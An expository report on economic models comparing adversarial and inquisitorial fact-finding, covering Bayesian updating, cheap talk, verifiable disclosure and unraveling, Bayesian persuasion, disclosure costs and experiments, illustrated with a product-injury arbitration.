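# Competing Advocates or a Neutral Investigator: Economic Models of Who Informs a Decision-Maker Better

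## The decision-maker's problem and the kinds of evidence

Economists compare two ways of informing a decision-maker who cannot gather the facts herself. She can listen to parties who want particular outcomes, or she can appoint an investigator with no stake in the decision. Courts, arbitrators and regulators all face this choice. Iossa and Palumbo (2002), in *Decision Rules and Information Provision*, note that civil-law countries give the taking of proof to an impartial investigator, while in common-law countries the two sides produce the evidence and question each other's witnesses. In competition cases, the European Commission does most of the investigating, while in the United States the firms involved largely control the fact-finding. A drawback of listening to the parties is that the information comes from what the legal scholar Chris William Sanchirico (2000) called "interested and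 potentially dishonest parties".

This report uses one dispute as its example throughout. A claimant says that a product injured him, and its maker denies it. An arbitrator who knows no toxicology must decide whether the product caused the injury. She can hear the claimant and the maker, each with hired consultants, or appoint an expert of her own.

The arbitrator is the decision-maker. The claimant and the maker are advocates, who supply evidence and gain from one particular decision whatever the truth is. The expert she appoints is a neutral investigator, who has no stake in her decision. Under an adversarial procedure, the opposed parties find and present the evidence on which she decides. Under an inquisitorial procedure, she or a neutral agent she appoints finds the evidence or controls what she hears. The American appeals judge Richard Posner (1999), in *An Economic Approach to the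 Law of Evidence*, likened the adversarial procedure to a debate and the inquisitorial one to a police investigation. He admitted that both comparisons are caricatures, since lawyers on the Continent also develop evidence and juries decide only a small fraction of American cases.

Neutrality is an assumption about motive, not effort or skill. In most of Iossa and Palumbo's model, the investigator draws a fixed wage and always reports truthfully, which is close to the most favourable assumption possible. Such an expert has clear appeal in the arbitrator's case. Iossa and Palumbo quote the economist Hyun Song Shin, who pointed out that hardly any scientific work is faultless and that it takes training to tell whether a given fault matters.

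### Updating a belief

Suppose the arbitrator starts by putting the chance that the product caused the injury at one in three. A laboratory then reports a positive result on a test that comes out positive 80 per cent of the time when the product caused the injury and 10 per cent of the time when it did not. Bayes' rule gives her updated belief, called her posterior belief. In 300 such disputes, the product would have caused the injury in 100, and the test would be positive in 80 of those. It would also be positive in 20 of the other 200. The product therefore caused the injury in 80 of the 100 disputes with a positive result, so her belief rises from 33 to 80 per cent. A negative result would have lowered it to 10 per cent, because the product caused the injury in 20 of the 200 disputes with a negative result.

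The calculation is quicker with odds. The prior odds are 1 to 2. The likelihood ratio is the chance of the result if the claim is true divided by its chance if the claim is false. Here it is 80/10, or 8. Multiplying the prior odds by 8 gives posterior odds of 8 to 2, or 4 to 1. Posner used the same numbers in an example of a bystander who testifies to a shooting.

The value of evidence depends on the decision-maker's prior belief and on how sure she has to be. Suppose the arbitrator finds for the claimant once her belief reaches one half. With a prior of one third, the claimant bears the burden of proof and loses if nobody presents any evidence. If the prior odds were 1 to 10, the same positive test would raise them only to 8 to 10, or about 44 per cent, and the claimant would still lose. If the standard were 9 to 1, one reading of "beyond reasonable doubt", odds of 4 to 1 would fall short.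 Posner concluded that evidence has no value if it leaves the belief on the same side of the threshold, however strong it looks on its own. That holds if no more evidence is coming, but in the 1-to-10 case a second, independent positive test of the same quality would raise the odds to 6.4 to 1, enough for the claimant to win under the one-half standard.

### Equilibrium

A decision-maker can use Bayes' rule to interpret a test result. When a party decides which results to show, Bayes' rule alone is not enough, so economists look for an equilibrium, a set of strategies and beliefs in which no participant gains by being the only one to change strategy.

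Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011), in *Competition in Persuasion*, give an example in which two companies each sell a drug, and each drug has a 20 per cent chance of working well for a given patient. Half the patients always buy whichever drug looks better. The other half buy the better drug only if it is more likely than not to work. Each company either reveals exactly whom its drug helps or reveals nothing. If both stay silent, each sells to 25 per cent of the patients. If both reveal, each sells to 34 per cent. If only one reveals, it sells to 20 per cent and its silent rival sells to 40 per cent. Each company therefore does better by staying silent whatever its rival does: it sells to 25 per cent rather than 20 if the rival is silent, and to 40 per cent rather than 34 if the rival reveals. Silence on both sides is the only equilibrium, meaning the outcome where self-interested choices are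 predicted to settle, although both companies and their patients would be better off if both revealed.

An equilibrium depends on beliefs as much as on strategies, and the arbitrator's beliefs about silence must fit the behaviour they lead to. Suppose she treats the maker's silence as meaningless. A maker with a damaging laboratory report will then say nothing, so silence will come disproportionately from makers with something to hide, and her belief will be wrong. When this reasoning is carried to its end, every informed party may have to disclose, a process economists call unraveling.

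### What a party can say

Models of advocacy differ mainly in what a party can do with its information. There are four common assumptions, and each is easiest to apply first to the claimant alone. Suppose he knows whether the product injured him, and the arbitrator initially believes there is a one-third chance that it did.

Economists call messages cheap talk when they carry no expense or penalty and prove nothing. The claimant wants an award whether or not the product hurt him, so he would send whichever message wins. The arbitrator therefore learns nothing from it and rejects the claim. Cheap talk is informative only when the speaker and listener want partly the same thing. *Learning from Experts* (Valsecchi, 2018) sets out the standard result, which Crawford and Sobel proved in 1982 for an expert whose preferred action always differs from the decision-maker's. The expert's reports divide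 the possible facts into a limited number of bands, so the decision-maker learns which band the fact falls in but never the exact fact. The reports are more informative when the expert's preferences are closer to the decision-maker's. There is also always an equilibrium in which the decision-maker ignores the reports.

Verifiable, or hard, evidence is evidence that a party can withhold but not fake. A hospital record with a traceable signature nearly fits this definition. If the claimant's record shows that the product caused the harm, he produces it. If it shows otherwise, he withholds it, and the arbitrator infers that it is unfavorable because he would have produced a favorable one. She is therefore fully informed even though the claimant does not care about the truth. Iossa and Palumbo contrast hard evidence with soft information, such as the impression a judge forms while watching a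 cross-examination, which may be accurate but which the judge could not prove to anyone else.

Much real evidence falls somewhere in between. A consultant can choose a flattering method or shade a report, but this costs money and carries some risk of exposure. Models of falsification, such as *Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Testimony* (Emons and Fluet, 2011), let parties misrepresent evidence in their own favour at a cost. In that paper's equilibrium, the two parties never both testify. One testifies when the evidence strongly favours it, and neither does when the evidence is close to what the arbiter already expected.

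Under the fourth assumption, the claimant commissions an investigation before he knows the cause and commits to letting the arbitrator see how it was done and what it found. This is Bayesian persuasion, which Kamenica and Gentzkow introduced in 2011. His best choice is a skewed test that always comes out positive when the product is to blame and comes out positive half the time when it is not. In 300 disputes, it gives 100 true positives and 100 false ones. The arbitrator knows the test is skewed, but a positive result still means the product is to blame with a probability of exactly one half, which is just enough for her to rule for the claimant. He therefore wins 200 of the 300 disputes, while a perfectly accurate test would have won him 100.

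*Rules and Commitment in Communication* (Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego, 2022) combines cheap talk, verifiable disclosure and Bayesian persuasion in a single model. The numbers above come from that paper, but its example is an urn of coloured balls rather than an injury claim. A sender first announces a plan for what to report in each case. She then learns the truth and may revise the plan in private. The probability that her message follows the original plan measures how far she can commit. If she can misreport freely, more commitment makes communication more informative because it stops her from always claiming the favourable state. If she can withhold the truth but not misreport it, more commitment makes communication less informative, because she can stick to a plan to withhold some information that she would otherwise abandon whenever the news was good.

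In a 2019 working paper, Fréchette and colleagues had 384 students at New York University play the game for money. They measured information as the correlation between the truth and the guess that a perfect Bayesian would make, where 0 is none and 1 is complete. In the sessions where the first plan held 80 per cent of the time and senders could lie, the announced plans scored 0.43 and the private revisions 0.02. Where senders could only withhold information, the plans scored 0.83 and the revisions 0.99. These differences are in the direction the theory predicts. The theory also predicts that the two rules yield equal information under full commitment, but senders conveyed more when they could not lie. Fréchette and colleagues favour the explanation that some senders act as though they had no power to commit, and so fail to exploit it. Students guessing the colour of a ball are quite different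 from litigants, and each game had a single sender, so the experiment does not test whether competition helps. It does show that the rules of evidence change behaviour among people who have never read the models.

Many of the disagreements between models of advocates and investigators arise because the models assume different kinds of evidence, so results that look contradictory may be compatible. Gentzkow and Kamenica's drug companies choose what to investigate, each about its own product only, and they reveal less when they compete than when they collude. In Shin's 1998 paper, as Gentzkow and Kamenica summarise it, two opposed parties always generate more information than one neutral observer. Those parties hold verifiable evidence, and they receive two independent findings while the observer receives one. In other models, the result also depends on whether anyone will bother to search.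 In Dewatripont and Tirole's *Advocates* (1999), gathering evidence takes effort that the employer cannot see, and the case for two advocates rests on that. Information is free in Gentzkow and Kamenica's model, so the same effect cannot arise there.

### Three yardsticks

Even under a single assumption about evidence, "better informed" can mean more than one thing. The table shows two measures for 300 disputes in which only the claimant speaks and the prior is one third.

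| What the claimant can do | Correlation between true cause and award | Correct decisions | Awards to the claimant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talk only | 0 | 200 | 0 |
| Show or withhold proof | 1 | 300 | 100 |
| Commit to a test of his choosing | 0.5 | 200 | 200 |

The decision-maker clearly learns more from the skewed test than from talk, but she decides 200 cases correctly either way. With talk alone, she turns away 100 people whom the product did injure. With the skewed test, she compensates all of them, along with 100 whom it did not injure. Whether the test improves her decisions depends on how much worse one error is than the other. Iossa and Palumbo build such weights into their model, where the loss from a wrong verdict is more than twice the loss from a noncommittal one. A decision-maker with no evidence therefore prefers the noncommittal verdict.

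The third yardstick is what the procedure costs, including hours, fees and the pay needed to get someone to search. Posner combined it with the second by seeking to minimize the sum of the expected cost of error and the cost of evidence. In the simplest version of his model, the chance of error is 1/(x + 1) after x units of evidence, and with stakes S and a cost c per unit, the best amount of evidence is the square root of S/c, minus 1. With $100,000 at stake and a cost of $1,000 per unit, the best amount is nine units. The chance of error is then 10 per cent, so the expected loss from error is $10,000, and the $9,000 spent on evidence brings the total to $19,000. Stopping at four units or going on to nineteen would raise the total to $24,000. A procedure that uncovers more facts can therefore be worse overall. The formula treats the money at stake as a fair measure of the social harm of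 a mistake, an assumption Posner called arbitrary but reasonable.

### How the question took shape

The belief that competition brings out the truth is much older than the models. Gentzkow and Kamenica trace the protection of free speech and a free press, limits on media ownership, and the adversarial trial to this belief. Economists have disagreed about whether adversarial trials are better than inquisitorial ones. Gordon Tullock argued that they are less accurate and more expensive, since much of what the parties spend goes into misleading the court. Posner answered that lawyers whose income depends on winning will search hard for evidence and for flaws in the other side's case, while a judge has less reason to work hard because outsiders can hardly tell how well he found the facts. Posner thought the American system might be superior to its Continental rivals.

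Neither Tullock nor Posner based his verdict on measured accuracy. Tullock conceded that his view of European courts was "more a matter of feeling", and Posner hedged his at most points. Reviewing the dispute in *Gordon Tullock's Critique of the Common Law*, Zywicki accepted that adversarial procedure costs more. He found no way to settle by reasoning alone whether it adds enough accuracy to justify the expense, and he thought its defenders should bear the burden of proof.

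The formal models broke the question into checkable conditions. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), Milgrom and Roberts tested the conventional wisdom that competition among interested parties brings out all the relevant information, assuming that evidence is verifiable. They found that competition may be unnecessary if the decision-maker is strategically sophisticated and knows both which facts matter and what the parties want. If she is unsophisticated or ill informed, competition is generally not enough, though sufficiently opposed interests among the parties can make up for what she lacks.

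## Verifiable evidence and why one interested party may reveal everything

Milgrom and Roberts's finding that competition may be unnecessary builds on an older argument about one party facing one listener. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, each published a version of it. Milgrom noted that his reasoning was essentially the same as that of a 1980 paper by Grossman. Milgrom modelled a salesman whose commission rises with his sales. The salesman can report or conceal any fact about the product but cannot misreport one, perhaps because a demonstration would expose him or because the law punishes false advertising. Milgrom asked when a buyer could rely on such a salesman and when the buyer should pay to gather his own information.

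### Five grades

Suppose a machine has a quality grade from 1 to 5, each equally likely. The seller holds a laboratory certificate stating the grade, which she can show or withhold but cannot alter. The buyer pays a price equal to the grade he expects.

If every seller keeps quiet, the buyer learns nothing and pays the average, 3. A seller with a grade 5 machine can get 5 by showing her certificate, and one with a grade 4 machine can get 4, so both show it. A buyer who understands this pays 2, the average of grades 1, 2 and 3, for a machine without a certificate, so the grade 3 seller shows hers too. The average of grades 1 and 2 is 1.5, so the grade 2 seller also shows hers. The grade 1 seller gets 1 whether or not she shows her certificate, and the buyer has learned the grade of every machine.

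This process is called unraveling. The steps are a way to find the equilibrium, and real sellers need not go through them in order. Milgrom's proof doesn't use them. Each seller can get a price at least equal to her machine's grade by showing her certificate, so the prices of the five machines add up to at least 15. If the buyer's beliefs are right on average, the prices add up to exactly 15. Each seller then gets exactly her grade, because one could get more only if another got less, and none of them has to accept less.

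Vague statements do not help the seller. If she says only that her machine "meets or exceeds" grade 3, the buyer concludes that it is exactly grade 3, because the owner of a grade 4 machine would have said so. The buyer draws the least favourable conclusion that the seller's report or silence allows, which Milgrom called extreme skepticism and which is also known as skeptical inference. The seller's best response is to disclose everything.

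In another equilibrium, the buyer ignores all reports, so the seller makes only uninformative ones. Milgrom thought it unreasonable for a buyer to ignore precise and relevant information, so he ruled this equilibrium out by requiring the buyer to act in his own interest after any report, including an unexpected one.

If a claimant's laboratory report settles the cause of his injury, the arbitrator can therefore rely on him alone and does not need the maker's consultants or an expert of her own.

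### What the argument assumes

This conclusion depends on five premises. The listener must know that the party has the evidence, know which decision the party wants, and be skeptical of silence. The evidence must be impossible to fake and free to show.

Suppose the buyer does not know whether the certificate holder works for the seller and wants a high price, or works for a rival buyer and wants a low one, and he thinks the two equally likely. If he pays 3 when she stays silent, she hides grades 1 and 2 when she wants a high price and grades 4 and 5 when she wants a low one. The hidden grades average 3, so his price is correct on average and this is an equilibrium. In four cases out of ten, however, he pays 3 for a machine of another grade. Skepticism does not help him, because he does not know whether she would hide a low grade or a high one.

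If anyone can forge a grade 5 certificate for nothing, certificates are cheap talk and the buyer pays 3 for every machine. Forgery does less damage if a seller can overstate her grade by at most one step. Sellers with grade 4 and grade 5 machines then both show a 5, and the buyer values those machines at 4.5. Only a grade 3 seller shows a 4, so he pays 3 when he sees one, and he discounts the lower certificates in the same way. He can't tell grades 4 and 5 apart, but he can still identify every lower grade.

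A buyer who is not skeptical and keeps paying 3 when the seller shows no certificate will receive machines of grades 1 and 2 at that price. Skepticism also requires knowing about the certificate, since a buyer who has never heard of it will not notice that it is missing.

### When the party may have no evidence

In Milgrom's model, the buyer can check even the salesman's statement "I have reported everything I know". Milgrom saw that this was extreme and suggested making the number of facts the salesman holds random and impossible to verify, but he did not pursue the idea. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) took up the related question of why company managers are reluctant to release earnings forecasts that would move the share price without affecting future earnings. In his model, investors cannot tell a manager who is hiding a bad forecast from one who has no forecast.

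The claimant can take the manager's role. He holds a laboratory report with probability p, and if he has no report, he cannot prove that. Let s be the belief the arbitrator would hold after seeing the report, and suppose every value of s from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Her starting belief is then one half, rather than the one third used earlier. Suppose also that she awards a share of full damages equal to her belief, so the claimant wants that belief to be as high as possible.

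He will show every report above some threshold t and hide the rest. The arbitrator meets silence in two situations. With probability 1 − p the claimant has no report, and her belief should stay at 1/2. With probability pt he is hiding a report, and because hidden reports lie evenly between 0 and t, their average is t/2. Her belief after silence is the weighted average:

[(1 − p) × 1/2 + pt × t/2] / (1 − p + pt)

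At the threshold, the claimant must be indifferent between showing his report, which gives him t, and staying silent. Setting the expression equal to t and simplifying gives pt² + 2(1 − p)t − (1 − p) = 0. The positive solution is

t = (√(1 − p) − (1 − p)) / p

Kartik, Lee and Suen (2026), in *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs*, give a general formula for one party and any distribution of evidence, which produces the same result. In their notation, the uniform case has an even prior, with signal densities 2s when the claim is true and 2(1 − s) when it is false. They also prove that the belief after silence is lowest at exactly this threshold.

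| Chance that the party has evidence | Threshold, and belief after silence | Cases that end in silence | Silences that hide something |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
| 75% | 0.33 | 50% | 50% |
| 96% | 0.17 | 20% | 80% |
| 99% | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |
| 100% | 0 | 0% | – |

Unraveling begins here as it did with the five grades, but it stops before every report is shown. At p = 0.75, if the arbitrator's belief after silence were one half, every claimant with a report above one half would show it. Silence would then be worth 0.35, so claimants with reports between 0.35 and 0.5 would show theirs too, which would lower its value to 0.334. The process settles at one third, and claimants with reports below that stay silent, because the honest claimants with nothing to show keep the value of silence up. Even with only a 1 per cent chance that the party has no evidence, claimants with reports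 below 0.09 stay silent.

The arbitrator's loss falls on particular people. Suppose full damages are $90,000 and p is 0.75. A claimant with no report should get $45,000 on the evidence but gets $30,000. A claimant who hides a report also gets $30,000, although the hidden reports would justify only $15,000 on average. Each group makes up a quarter of all cases, so the underpayments and overpayments cancel in total, but not for individual claimants. Raising p to 0.96 reduces the average amount misdirected from $3,750 to $1,200 per case, but a claimant without a report then gets only $15,000, because the arbitrator is almost certain that silent claimants are hiding a report.

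When the decision-maker must choose yes or no, the same reporting plan is still an equilibrium, but the harm from concealment depends on how strong a belief she needs to say yes. At p = 0.75, concealment does no harm if she needs a belief of one half, because the parties hiding reports would have lost anyway and she is indifferent when a party has no evidence. If she needs only 0.4, the claimants without reports, a quarter of all cases, lose when they should win. If she needs only 0.2, as a regulator might before ordering a warning label, every silent party wins, including the 15 per cent of all parties who are hiding a report below 0.2.

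### The cost of showing and the cost of hiding

Showing evidence usually costs something. Kartik and colleagues mention that a firm in litigation needs lawyers to sort and redact documents, and that a drinks company would reveal its secret recipe by listing its ingredients. Hiding evidence can also be expensive. In January 2015, the American road-safety regulator fined Honda $70 million for failing to report hundreds of death and injury claims over 11 years. Kartik and colleagues' model uses the difference between the two costs. This is a disclosure cost when showing is more expensive and a concealment cost when hiding is more expensive.

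A disclosure cost prevents full disclosure even when the arbitrator is certain that the party has evidence. Suppose presenting a report costs the claimant $9,000, a tenth of full damages. If he certainly has a report, he hides it when it supports less than 0.2 of full damages, because a report of 0.2 leaves him with 0.1 after the cost, the same as silence. If the chance that he has a report is 75 per cent, the disclosure cost raises the threshold from 0.33 to 0.44, while a concealment cost of the same size would lower it from 0.33 to 0.24. A concealment penalty of half the full damages would bring out every report, because he would gain nothing by hiding even the worst one.

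Disclosure costs also allow more than one equilibrium. Suppose that showing a certificate costs 0.6 in the five-grade example. If the buyer thinks that only grade 1 sellers stay silent, a silent seller gets 1, so a grade 2 seller does better by showing a certificate and getting 1.4. If the buyer thinks that both grades 1 and 2 stay silent, a silent seller gets 1.5, so the grade 2 seller does better by staying silent. Sellers' choices make either belief correct, but the buyer learns more under the first.

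The claimant would prefer the equilibrium with less disclosure. The arbitrator's beliefs are right on average, so the claimant's average award is $45,000 however often he discloses. With a $9,000 disclosure cost and a 75 per cent chance of holding a report, he spends about $3,800 per case on average, which changes how awards vary between cases but not their average. He pays because silence would lower his award once he has a good report. If he could commit in advance never to show anything, he would save the money.

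Kartik and colleagues show that lower disclosure costs never hurt a decision-maker who faces one party, provided that we compare the best equilibrium at each cost level or the worst at each. When she faces two parties, lower costs can hurt her.

### Deciding in secret whether and what to learn

In Dye's model, chance determines whether the party has evidence, but a real claimant can decide whether to have a test done. If testing is free and secret, he cannot lose by testing, since he can show a good result and hide a bad one. The arbitrator should therefore assume he has tested. This returns p to 1 and the threshold to zero, so a claimant who says he never had the test done gets nothing.

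If the test costs money, the outcome depends on what the arbitrator expects. If she expects everyone to test, she awards nothing to a claimant who stays silent. Testing brings an average award of half the damages, so it is worthwhile at any cost below $45,000. If she expects nobody to test, she awards a silent claimant half the damages. A claimant who tests and hides any result below one half gets five eighths on average, so testing is worthwhile only if it costs less than an eighth of the damages, or $11,250. If the cost is between $11,250 and $45,000, either expectation would prove correct.

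If a claimant instead has a strict duty to disclose every result he obtains, the arbitrator can believe him when he says that he has none. His expected award is then one half whether or not he tests, so he will not pay for a test. A penalty for concealment therefore brings out the evidence that parties already hold but weakens their reason to look for more. A court that relies on one interested party may have to choose between getting existing evidence disclosed and encouraging the search for more.

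A party can also choose what kind of test to run. *Covert Learning and Disclosure* (Escudé, 2024) studies a sender who can learn about a yes-or-no question for free. The listener sees neither the investigation nor its result, and rules of proof limit what the sender can say. If some message would leave the sender better off than the listener's starting belief does, even when the listener reads that message as skeptically as possible, then in every equilibrium the listener learns exactly what the sender learned. This holds even when the sender can prove only part of what she knows, although unraveling would typically fail in that case if she had been given her information rather than choosing it.

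The sender can still influence the decision by choosing what not to find out. Take the earlier case with a prior of one third and a standard of one half, in which a skewed public test won the claimant 200 disputes out of 300. Suppose he can now test in secret but can prove how likely his claim is to be true given his findings. He will run the same skewed test and win the same 200 disputes. The arbitrator learns everything the claimant knows, but the claimant has chosen a test that does not show which of the 200 claims are false. This result depends on the strong assumption that he can prove what all his findings add up to. It would not apply if he could run ten tests and show only the best one.

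Escudé also finds that the listener does best to accept conclusive proof and give no credit to anything weaker. In the injury example, a claimant who gets no credit for partial evidence can win only by learning the truth. He runs an accurate test and wins the 100 disputes in which the product was to blame, and the arbitrator decides all 300 correctly instead of 200. The rule works because the sender in this model can learn the truth with certainty at no cost. Conclusive proof is available in few toxicological disputes, and where it is not, an arbitrator who applied the rule would reject every claimant the product had injured.

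If the sender cannot prove anything that improves on the starting belief, learning and revealing nothing is always an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium is better for her. This condition always holds in cheap talk.

### How people read silence in experiments

All these results assume that the listener interprets silence correctly. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this in a laboratory game between a sender with private information and a receiver. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld was closely related to how they said they expected receivers to respond, and their expectations were accurate on average. But many receivers were not skeptical enough about withheld information unless they had repeated feedback.

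The five grades show how this kind of trust can stop unraveling. Suppose three buyers in five think that a machine without a certificate is of average grade, 3, and the other two interpret silence correctly. If only grade 1 sellers were silent, they would receive an average price of 2.2, which is more than a grade 2 seller gets by showing her certificate, so she stays silent too. The trusting buyers now pay 3 for machines that average 1.5. Their mistake also affects the skeptical buyers, who pay the right price on average but can no longer tell grade 1 from grade 2. If fewer than half the buyers were trusting, there would still be an equilibrium in which every seller above grade 1 showed her certificate.

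This is compatible with the near-perfect score that Fréchette and colleagues recorded for senders who could withhold information but not lie, because the score does not measure what the students who received the messages believed.

Later experiments have mostly started from the receivers' error. *Naivety about hidden information* (Montero and Sheth, 2019) describes this error as naivety, attributes the failure of unraveling to it, and examines what makes it larger or smaller. In the experiment in *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning*, senders who could disclose two attributes instead of one revealed more unfavourable information, because they expected receivers to be suspicious if they disclosed only one of the two. Receivers did not in fact become more skeptical, but they were better informed because the senders had overestimated their skepticism.

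Kirchsteiger, Lenaerts and Suchon found a case in which voluntary disclosure worked as well as compulsory disclosure, which surprised them in light of earlier work. Their participants played a prisoner's dilemma with strangers, in which the player who moved first took a risk by cooperating. The second player's past behaviour could be hidden, shown by choice or shown by rule. Players with good records chose to show them because they expected silence to suggest a bad one. It may be easier to see why someone would hide a bad record than to work out which numbers a sender would keep back.

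For arbitrators and judges, the finding about feedback is probably the most important. In the laboratory, a receiver can learn after each round what the silent sender was hiding. An arbitrator who interprets silence too generously may never discover the mistake, because a party who has hidden a report has no reason to produce it after the award. Arbitrators and judges may therefore learn less skepticism from experience than laboratory subjects learn from a few dozen rounds of a game.

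## What a second party with opposite interests adds

An arbitrator who trusts a silent party can still learn what that party is hiding if an opponent has the same report and gains by producing it. Milgrom and Roberts worked out when such an opponent makes up for a decision-maker's lack of skepticism or knowledge.

A skeptical arbitrator who knows what a party wants needs no opponent, as the five-grade example showed. If she is trusting or ill informed, a second party is generally not enough. Suppose two people claim that the same product injured them, and both have a laboratory report that puts the chance at 30 per cent. If nobody shows the report, the arbitrator keeps her starting belief of one half and awards each of them half of full damages. Both stay silent because the report would lower their awards, and ten more claimants with copies of it would do the same.

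Gentzkow and Kamenica, citing Milgrom and Roberts's paper, write that all the information is revealed if, whatever the truth is, at least one party wants it known.

### Two informed opponents and a trusting arbitrator

Now the second party is the maker instead of another claimant. Both sides hold the report, neither can alter it, and showing it is free. Full damages are $90,000, and the arbitrator awards a share equal to her belief. Her belief starts at one half, so she awards $45,000 if both sides stay silent. If the chance in the report is 70 per cent, the claimant shows it and gets $63,000. If it is 30 per cent, the maker shows it and pays $27,000. If it is exactly one half, neither side gains by showing it, and the $45,000 award is correct anyway. The arbitrator ends up with the correct belief in every case, although she infers nothing from silence.

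She does not need a sensible starting belief either. If she wrongly began at 90 per cent, the claimant would show only reports above that figure, and the maker would show all those below it. She also does not need to know which side wants what. In the earlier example, a buyer who could not tell whether a certificate holder wanted a high or a low price paid the wrong price in four cases out of ten. If he faced one person of each kind, both with the certificate, one would show grades 4 and 5 and the other grades 1 and 2. He would pay 3 when both stayed silent, so he would pay the right price every time.

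The argument also applies to a file of many documents. Suppose there are ten test results, and the arbitrator reads a complete file correctly but may badly misread a partial one. The claimant can secure at least the correct award by producing all ten results, and the maker can ensure in the same way that he pays no more than that. Since one side receives exactly what the other pays, the equilibrium award must be correct, even if neither side produces the whole file.

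With a yes-or-no decision, she may learn less but still decides correctly. Suppose her belief starts at one half and she finds for the claimant at one half or more. The maker will show any report that would bring her belief below one half. A claimant with a report that would raise it to 70 per cent wins without showing it.

Milgrom and Roberts found that competition can also replace skepticism when the decision-maker wants what is good for the parties. For example, a regulator might want two firms' combined profits to be as large as possible and, without any information, choose a standard that gives each firm $5 million. If the facts favour a different standard that would give one firm $4 million and the other $8 million, the second firm will prove those facts. Whenever full information would lead her to a choice with a higher total, at least one firm must gain from it.

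All of this assumes that both sides have the evidence and can prove what it shows. Lipman and Seppi relaxed the second assumption in 1995 by studying parties who can prove only part of what they know.

### A fact that both sides want to hide

Opponents in a dispute rarely have opposite interests in every fact. Suppose the claimant was hurt as a paid volunteer in an unlicensed trial of the product. The rules give volunteers in such trials no damages and fine the maker $90,000. A trusting arbitrator who hears nothing about the trial awards $45,000. If the trial came to light, the claimant would lose that sum and the maker would pay $90,000 instead of $45,000. Neither mentions it, so she awards damages that the rules don't allow.

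A skeptical arbitrator who knows that such trials take place can infer one when both sides are silent, because one side or the other would have shown her any ordinary laboratory report. If she treats silence that way, the claimant gains by showing any report that gives his claim some chance, and the maker gains by showing any report that leaves some doubt, so both stay silent only when there was a trial.

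She needs both parties for this. The claimant alone would get nothing for either the trial or a report that clears the product, so he would have no reason to help her tell them apart. The maker alone would lose $90,000 through either the trial or a report that proves the claim. This is one of the settings where Milgrom and Roberts found that neither competition nor sophisticated skepticism is enough without the other. An arbitrator who had never heard of unlicensed trials would still award $45,000.

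A side payment can give opposing parties a shared interest in hiding information. Suppose a report proves the claim but would also expose the maker to a million dollars in claims from other customers. The maker could offer the claimant $200,000 to withdraw, more than the arbitrator would award. Both would be better off than if the report came out, so the claimant would no longer want to reveal it.

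### When either side may lack the evidence

A laboratory may send its report to only one side. *Strategic Information Revelation when Experts Compete to Influence* (Bhattacharya and Mukherjee, 2011; journal version 2013) models experts who each either know the truth or know nothing. An expert's quality is the chance that he knows the truth, and his agenda is the decision he wants whatever the truth is. An informed expert can pretend to know nothing, but he cannot misreport.

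In the injury claim, every level of support is again equally likely, and each side independently has a 75 per cent chance of holding the report. A claimant appearing alone before a skeptical arbitrator would show every report above one third. Once the maker appears too, the claimant shows only reports above one half and the maker shows those below it. If neither shows a report, the arbitrator's estimate stays at one half, because a claimant hiding a weak report is as likely as a maker hiding a strong one. Silence no longer counts against the claimant in particular, so he also hides reports between one third and one half.

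Kartik and colleagues prove more generally that when two opposed parties share one piece of evidence and can show it for free, each discloses less than it would alone. They conclude that some decision-makers would therefore prefer to face either party alone, but this is not true in the example. With both sides present, the arbitrator sees the report 75 per cent of the time, whatever it contains. With only the claimant, she sees it 75 per cent of the time if it is above one third and never if it is below. By ignoring the low reports, she could have the same information as with the claimant alone, so the maker's presence cannot make her worse off.

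An ally of the claimant, such as another person with the same injury whose award will match his, might help her more than the maker does. Suppose she hears the ally instead, and the ally also has a 75 per cent chance of holding the report. The table shows the average gap between her award and the one the report would justify, to the nearest $100.

| Who appears | Skeptical arbitrator | Arbitrator who stays at one half after silence |
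|---|---|---|
| The claimant alone | $10,000 | $14,100 |
| The claimant and an ally | $3,600 | $12,000 |
| The claimant and the maker | $5,600 | $5,600 |

The skeptical arbitrator does best with two people who both want her to side with the claimant. A report that favours the claimant reaches her unless both allies lack it, which happens one time in 16. If she heard the claimant and the maker instead, she would miss a quarter of these reports, because the maker would never show them. When both allies are silent, she infers that they probably have something to hide and her belief falls to 0.2, so they show any report that would put it above 0.2. This agrees with one of Bhattacharya and Mukherjee's main findings, that identical but extreme agendas may serve a judge better than conflicting ones.

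The ranking reverses for the trusting arbitrator. Allies hide everything below one half from her, and a second ally hardly helps. Opponents leave her exactly as well informed as her skeptical colleague. Without repeated feedback, people in Jin and colleagues' laboratory game were not skeptical enough about silence, so the case for hearing opponents is probably stronger in practice than it appears from the left-hand column.

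Bhattacharya and Mukherjee also found that raising an expert's quality can lower the judge's expected payoff. Kartik and colleagues note that in that model, where sending messages is free, an extra expert does harm only if experts want something other than the highest or lowest possible award, for example if an expert prefers a middling award to either extreme. A claimant who always wants a higher award and a maker who always wants a lower one do not have such preferences.

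### When the two sides hold different evidence

In many disputes each side commissions its own consultants, so the two sides hold different reports. Kartik and colleagues built their main model for this case. The claim is either true or false. Each party independently has some chance of holding a report, whose contents depend on whether the claim is true but not on the other side's report. A party with a report can show it or claim to have none, and both parties decide at the same time. Each wants the decision-maker to think the claim is either as likely or as unlikely as possible. A party may also face a cost for showing a report or for hiding one.

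If showing and hiding are both free, each party behaves exactly as it would alone. The claimant who would show every report above one third on his own still shows them all when the maker is also present, however much the maker discloses. The arbitrator therefore gains a second source without learning any less from the first. Each party discloses less than it would alone if showing is costly, and more if hiding is costly.

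These results rest on a theorem from Kartik, Lee and Suen's *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (2019), published in 2021 as *Information Validates the Prior*. When two people hold different beliefs, each expects new information to bring the other's belief closer to his own on average, and more informative evidence to bring it closer still.

The laboratory test from the start, which comes out positive 80 per cent of the time when the claim is true and 10 per cent when it is false, can illustrate this. Suppose the arbitrator thinks the claim has a one-third chance of being true, and the claimant, after reading his own report, thinks it has a two-thirds chance. She will move to 80 per cent after a positive result and to 10 per cent after a negative one. She expects a positive result a third of the time, so on average she expects her belief to stay at one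 third. The claimant expects a positive result 57 per cent of the time, so he expects her to end up at about 50 per cent on average. If the test were perfectly accurate, he would expect her to end up at his own two thirds on average. A maker who privately put the claim at 10 per cent would expect the original test to bring her down to about 22 per cent on average.

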